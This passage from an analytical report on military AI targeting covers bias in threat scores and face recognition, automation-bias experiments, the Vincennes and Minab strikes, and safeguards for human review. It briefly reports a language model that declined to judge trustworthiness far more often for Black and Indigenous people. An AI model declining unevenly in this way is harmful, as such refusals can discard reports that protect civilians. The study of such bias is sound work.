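| Fighters flagged | 7,000 of 10,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 1,750 of 90,000 | 175 of 99,000 |
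| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | about 1.9% | about 0.18% |

Innocent people in group A are flagged at 11 times the rate of innocent people in group B. The army could have equal false-positive rates and equally reliable flags for both groups if it caught a different share of the fighters in each. But to match group B's false-positive rate while keeping 80% of flags correct, it could catch only about 6% of the fighters in group A.

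Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Suppose fighters have the same average score x in both groups, and civilians have the same average score y. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). Since x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be equal too, unless the scores are perfect, with every fighter at 1 and every civilian at 0.

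A gap in false-positive rates therefore doesn't prove that anyone built the software badly. Equally reliable flags don't prove that it is fair either, because their reliability is measured against labels that may be wrong. If half the people labelled as fighters in group A were only suspects, and the software flagged real fighters and suspects at the same rate, only 3,500 of its 8,750 flags in that group (40%) would be correct, although the army's records would still show 80%.

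### Which equality matters when the result is death

A commander needs to know how likely a flagged man is to be a fighter, so from the commander's point of view, flags should be equally reliable in every group. If 95% of flags were right in one group and 80% in another, an army that attacked everyone flagged would be treating a wrongful killing as at most 19 times as bad as a missed fighter in the first group but at most four times as bad in the second, and so valuing innocent people in the second group less.

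An innocent man who has not been flagged cares more about his chance of being flagged, which is about 1 in 51 in group A and 1 in 566 in group B. A defender of the score can correctly say that the difference in this example reflects where the fighters are, but the innocent man in group A is not responsible for that.

Equal false-positive rates are still a poor aim in themselves. The army could equalise them by loosening the cut-off for group B until it flagged 1,750 more civilians there, which would make nobody in group A safer. Or it could tighten the cut-off for group A, which would reduce the civilians flagged there from 1,750 to about 160 but let more fighters escape. For lethal force, it is better to first require reliable flags in each group and then reduce the false-positive rate where it is highest. If 99% of flags had to be right and the software could still catch 70% of fighters,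 it would wrongly flag about 71 civilians in group A and seven in group B. The ratio would still be about ten to one, but far fewer civilians would be in danger.

Under IHL, by contrast, whether someone may be attacked depends on what that person is or does. Suppose the army sees two men, one from group A and one from group B, visit a certain warehouse at night, which fighters are ten times as likely to do as civilians. Given the base rates, the man from group A is about 53% likely to be a fighter and the man from group B about 9%. Both figures are statistically correct, but they differ only because of what other people have done. The law lets soldiers attack an enemy soldier because he belongs to an army, but belonging to an ethnic group or living in a district does not make someone a member of an armed force.

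Lawyers disagree about how far this limits a target profile. Some experts cited by SIPRI think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target individually, while others say the law leaves armies broad discretion. An army could respect the presumption of civilian status by using group statistics only to lower a person's score, but it would then miss some fighters in group A.

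IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment based on race, religion, sex or similar criteria. The rule clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but SIPRI considers its application to targeting an open question. A person detained after a biased face match may therefore have a clearer complaint than the family of someone bombed because of a biased score. The duty to take precautions fills part of this gap, because an army can breach it through negligence, for instance by ignoring a bias it should have foreseen.

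### Face-recognition tests

The best measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from developers around the world. In 2019, NIST found that false-positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, with the highest rates among West African, East African and East Asian people. False-negative rates varied less, often by a factor of less than three.

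NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated in December 2025) describes a more recent test, in which algorithms searched for people in a database of about 350,000 travellers. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database produced a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would be about 40%. Part of the gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match. With another algorithm, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. With a third, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women.

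False match rates for young men matter most in a search for fighters. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched two different Eastern European men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two different West African men about once in 1,550. It wrongly matched two different Nigerian women over 65 once in 72 comparisons.

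These small rates add up when the software compares each face with a long list. Suppose a checkpoint has a watchlist of 1,000 young men from the same region as the young men passing through. At a false match rate of one in 24,000, the software would match about 4% of innocent men to someone on the list. At one in 1,550, it would match about 48%. The calculation assumes separate comparisons, and some algorithms search differently, which keeps false alarms steadier. But a checkpoint in a local war is close to the worst case, since false matches are much more common between people of the same sex and region.

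The gaps between groups appeared even though NIST used good photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they can arise when a group is under-represented in the training images. Poor lighting or a badly angled camera mainly causes missed matches, but Grother shows that very low resolution can also produce false matches. It is still unclear whether bad images widen or narrow the gaps, so these figures cannot be applied directly to drone footage.

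Software for finding faces can be made fairer, as the algorithm with the small gap shows. Some Chinese algorithms also have low false-match rates on Chinese faces. But errors still lead to wrongful arrests, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

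### Language models

Armies are starting to question language models about people, and researchers have tested whether such models' answers depend on a person's group. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls in two languages, varying the religion, race or gender of the people described, and asked how urgently the police should respond. In six of the 15 scenarios, such as a stabbing in progress, every model gave the call the priority reserved for ongoing violence, whoever the suspect was. Substantial bias appeared only in the other nine scenarios and was concentrated where the transcript contained no signs of a threat.

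This pattern is worrying for threat scoring because armies use scores to find people whose behaviour is ambiguous. They don't need a score to recognise a man firing a rocket as a threat. A supplier who tested a model only on such clear cases could honestly report almost no bias.

Leaving out a group's name only partly reduces bias. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with names typical of them in questions designed to draw out stereotypes. Bias generally fell, but every model still showed some in ambiguous cases, and smaller models tended to show more.

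A model can be biased against a group without treating its members as suspicious, by declining more often to judge whether to trust them. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how far models trust people who report something. A larger OpenAI model declined to judge in 33–39% of sessions and gave full trust in nearly all the others. A smaller one, set to reason at length, declined more often for every description of a Black person than for any description of a white person, and it declined 67% of the time for "Indigenous". Declining can be dangerous even when it looks cautious, because an army that loses a report that families are sheltering in a building may bomb them.

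*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models' advice also varied by country, notably on military escalation, but the study covered states, not individuals.

None of these tests covers a system that an army uses to choose human targets. SIPRI's conclusions rest on published work, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The reports from Gaza's checkpoints come from witnesses and give no error rates. No army is known to have released false-positive rates by ethnicity, religion, sex or age for a targeting system. There are good reasons to expect bias in these systems, but outsiders can't say how large it is or, in some cases, which group it harms.

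### Human judgement is biased too

Defenders of threat scores can point out that soldiers have prejudices too. In 2002 the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues published a video-game experiment in which players had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Players shot armed Black men faster than armed white men. When they had less time, they also shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In a 2008 Australian version, players were more likely to shoot at people wearing Muslim headgear.

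This "shooter bias" is real, but it is small on average and varies a lot. A 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies found differences of a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. When Correll's team tested police officers, they found a similar bias in reaction speed but less in decisions to shoot. In a 2016 study with a realistic simulator, officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. Most of this research concerns American students and police, so it gives little idea of how soldiers in a foreign city would behave.

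Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, replies that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. That can happen, as the patrol example shows, but it isn't inevitable. A more general danger is that a single model applies the same bias to everyone it scores, while officers' prejudices may differ. However, human rules can be just as uniform, as when officials decided to count all men of military age as combatants.

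Software is easier to test for bias than an officer, because an auditor can submit the same file a thousand times with only the name changed, and an officer would notice. Grother also reports that software compares unfamiliar faces far better than people do, especially when the person comes from a group the reviewer rarely sees. Replacing face-recognition software with soldiers holding photographs could therefore cause more errors. It is much less clear whether software is better than people at threat scoring, because people supply the labels it learns from, and their prejudices can enter the score that way.

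### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to audit the software separately for each group, and SIPRI suggests making this part of the legal review of new weapons. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags no more than 1 in 1,000 civilians in a group, an army would need to test it on about 3,000 people known to be civilians and find no wrong flags (the "rule of three"). Six ethnic or religious groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combinations, which would require about 108,000 civilians. An army might assemble them from doctors, aid workers and pensioners, but those people don't behave like the young labourers whom the software is most likely to confuse with fighters.

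A much easier test for bias is to change a name or district in a file and score it again, which doesn't require knowing who is a fighter. This shows whether that detail affects the score, but not whether the phone data acts as a proxy for it. Auditors also need access to the training data. Some officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without seeing this data, but many military systems are built on general-purpose models from private companies, which may keep it secret.

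Removing ethnicity or religion from the data can make threat scores less fair. Suppose half of all fighters use prepaid phones, as do half of migrant workers but only one in 20 other civilians. Among migrants, a prepaid phone is then no evidence that someone is a fighter. A model that has no way to recognise migrants will still raise their scores for having one, whereas a model with that information could learn to ignore the phone when scoring migrants. However, an army that wants representative data on every minority has to watch every minority more closely.

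Separate thresholds work best where someone can measure the errors. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. If an army applies that threshold to everyone, it protects the worst-affected group and reduces false matches in the others, but it also misses more true matches. An army could correct each group's threat scores so that 90% of people with a score of 90% are fighters, but only if it knew who the fighters were. If it has labelled people wrongly, the corrected scores will repeat those errors. An armed group that learned of a stricter threshold for one community could also recruit from that community.

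Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured a narrower limit, such as the Red Cross proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. That limit would not affect Lavender, which is a decision-support system. A ban on scoring people would stop one flawed model from marking tens of thousands of people within weeks, but it wouldn't end biased killing, since signature strikes didn't need scores.

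There is a strong case for banning scores as grounds for an attack, because the other remedies require knowing who is a fighter, and armies seldom know this. The case for a ban is weaker when scores are used only to open an inquiry. If inquiries cleared 95% of the innocent people flagged in the example, about 88 would remain flagged in group A and nine in group B. But an innocent member of group A would still be 11 times as likely to remain flagged as an innocent member of group B, even if every investigator treated both groups alike.

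## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Even a biased threat score is much less dangerous if investigators clear 95% of the innocent people they examine. Every control point depends on a similar assumption that reviewers will catch errors, because a person who approves whatever the software recommends only delays the attack. Experiments on how many errors people catch have produced conflicting results, and hardly anyone has measured this in war.

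### The arithmetic of review

Review makes a target list more accurate only if the reviewer refuses a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer refuses 5% at random. On average, this removes 5 wrong targets and 45 right ones. The 95 remaining errors are 9.5% of the original recommendations, down from 10%, but they are still 10% of the 950 targets the army then attacks.

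A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors and each reviewer catches half of them. If their misses are independent, about 25 errors get past both. If both look at the same picture and make the same mistakes, 50 do. Adding reviewers doesn't help with errors that none of them can see, so if 50 of the errors come from an out-of-date database they all rely on, ten reviewers will miss those 50 just as one would.

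Better software can also make reviewers less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more mistakes of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors of software that is wrong 10% of the time, but only a tenth of the errors of a new version that is wrong 2% of the time. The share of all outputs with an uncaught error falls from 5% to 1.8%, so the army should still prefer the new version, but the share with an error the reviewer catches falls from 5% to 0.2%.

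### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were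 random and contradicted the participants half the time.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot disagreed | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 54% | 41% |

Participants had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. The robot's human appearance mattered little, since participants changed almost as many answers with a plain text box as with a talking humanoid.

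However, these people were relying on their memory of a brief image, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with, and it is reasonable to follow a partner who seems competent when you are unsure. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer when they have no other evidence to consult. An officer who sees only a name and a threat score is in much the same position.

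In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

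Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The rate includes switches to right answers, so it measures how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did. The average participant had got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

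### Experiments with soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better performance at the task. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the civilians barely responded to the description.

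Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

An Australian experiment found that AI advice, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to officer cadets' decisions to shoot or hold fire. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. In one set of films, the cadets made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so there were errors that correct labels could have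 prevented. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They were less willing to approve strikes recommended by the system than strikes recommended by human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that more detailed information removed this gap and that the team found no automation bias. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

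The result is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a reviewer can approve fewer strikes without getting better at telling wrong targets from right ones. It is also unclear whether the extra information helped, since making people more willing to approve a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound.

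Advice from a person can be as influential as advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the advice made their decisions worse. But it suggests that replacing software with a human analyst would not by itself make a reviewer more independent.

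### Does expertise help?

Cadets are better stand-ins for officers than online volunteers, but they have little experience and nobody dies when they are wrong. Experienced doctors are a useful comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

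| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right after a wrong suggestion. They could see the mammogram throughout, so this is a clearer case of automation bias than the drone game.

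Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

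In one set of experiments, AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software. For an army, this means a reviewer should handle the parts of a decision that people do better, such as noticing that an explanation makes no sense in a particular town, instead of repeating the software's whole task. Adding explanations or confidence levels did not significantly improve the results on average.

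Simulations can compare ways of organising the work. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants who judged the guilt of imaginary defendants with faulty AI support were more accurate if they gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's. The West Point cadets also had to answer first, which may partly explain why they resisted bad advice so well. But no experiment of this kind can establish what percentage of errors officers in a real headquarters will catch. Real stakes may make them more careful, while fatigue, rank and pressure from above may make them less so.

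### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

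Kahn and colleagues cite the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal but the crew had to work out what it was. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military signal. The inquiry attributed much of the misreporting to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

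The Patriot crews of 2003 failed to catch a wrong classification, but reviewers can also add errors, as the Vincennes's crew did when it misread correct data. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets ten wrong. If its operators correct five of those but wrongly overrule 1% of the other 990, they add about ten errors, and the total rises from ten to about 15. Whether review helps depends on how many errors officers correct and how many they add, so an army that records only the corrections will overestimate the value of its reviewers.

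### One target every 86 seconds

In the war on Iran in 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because staff prepared many of the targets beforehand and several people could work at once. The number of working hours available per target is a more useful figure.

According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. If both groups worked round the clock on 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people would have 48 hours of labour for each target, while 20 people would have 29 minutes to cover every task. Some of the lost hours went on copying coordinates between computers, and there is no need to restore those. But staff who handle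 a target for hours also have more chances to notice that something is wrong with it.

Speed also raises the total number of mistakes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 10% of the human-found targets were in fact wrong, there would be ten wrongful attacks a year. If careful review cut the AI system's error rate to 1%, there would still be more than 180. His own concern, which better review would not address, is that even if every target were lawful, the army would cause far more destruction because it would now be able to attack everything the law allows.

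### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab. The fullest account is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of failures:

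- American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures showed that walls had separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and painted walls by 2018.
- An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but noted them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The old classification went into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours.
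- Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve the group.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says that the quality of the data and the job of spotting faulty intelligence are other people's responsibility, and that nothing shows its software failed. This fits the officials' account, because the software may have worked as designed while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform. Palantir has since added that check to Maven, and a person familiar with the work told the newspaper that it has already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the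 strike.

The reporting also does not show that software decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) blamed the people who had supplied out-of-date data, not AI. But a final human decision does little to prevent an error if the person making it has no way of seeing the error. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target.

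The officials said the Pentagon's investigation had been all but complete for several months by September. It was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In a report that is not legally binding, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

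American targeting traditionally involves at least six kinds of people: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each group independently caught half of all errors, only one error in 64 would get past them all. At Minab, the later groups seem to have worked from the same wrong classification, so their checks were not independent. Someone who looked at a recent satellite image or found the school's website would have been more useful than another approval. It is unclear whether the missing civilian-harm specialists would have done either.

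### Green's objection to human oversight

The American scholar Ben Green argues that a requirement for human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mostly on civilian uses such as courts and public benefits. His argument has three steps:

1. *People are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them.* They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and often can't tell which is which.
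2. *The policies nevertheless make faulty software look safe.* An agency can buy a system that it could not defend on its own merits, because a person will check the results.
3. *When the system fails, the blame falls on that person.* The officials who bought it and the company that sold it escape.

Minab partly fits this pattern. Blaming people rather than AI may be accurate, but it does little to identify who decided how much time and information those people would have.

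The first step is too sweeping for military use. The West Point cadets mostly resisted wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel were more sceptical of software than of human analysts. Abolishing human review would also not remove the software, and an army under pressure might keep using it without the check, which would leave civilians worse off wherever reviewers do catch errors.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. This is a sensible rule for armies too. Suppose an army can accept one wrongful attack in 100, but ten of every 100 targets its software selects are wrong. A reviewer who never refused a real target would have to catch about 91% of the errors to meet that limit. Until tests show that its reviewers can do this, the army should judge the system as if it had no reviewers.

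### What real review requires

Reviewers need time to catch errors. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, a commander receives a target recommendation at 2.47 am from a partner's model that he cannot fully audit, and has ninety seconds to respond. An army can avoid this time pressure in planned attacks by letting its reviewers set the pace. For example, thirty reviewers who work ten hours a day and spend half an hour on each target can examine 600 targets a day, so the army should not attack more than that. Reviewers also need rest. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

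Besides the score, reviewers need the original images and reports, their dates, and at least one source the software did not use. They should record their own view before seeing the recommendation. They also need to see what the software rejected. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a system presents a single best target and filters out the alternatives before the commander knows they exist. The agents that Davidovic warns about make this harder to avoid because they select which evidence to gather as well as how to interpret it.

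A reviewer's refusal to approve a target should stop the attack unless someone more senior overrules it in writing and gives new evidence. Reviewers may approve bad targets because of their orders rather than because they trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the Israeli army's use of the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, training the reviewers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

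Tracking how often reviewers refuse the machine's targets can show whether they are missing errors. If they refuse a far smaller share than audits find to be wrong, they are missing most of the errors. A high refusal rate proves less, since they may be refusing valid targets and approving mistaken ones. Commanders should not set a refusal quota, because reviewers could meet it by refusing targets at random.

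*Planted test cases.* Airport security services insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same with false targets, such as a school with an old military classification, provided that a separate safeguard removes any that reviewers approve. It should also plant some known real targets to count wrongful refusals. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 60 false targets in a row to show that they miss fewer than 5%. If one case in 50 were a false target, a headquarters reviewing 600 cases a day would reach 60 in five days. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, so the army would have to add new kinds as it learned from its mistakes.
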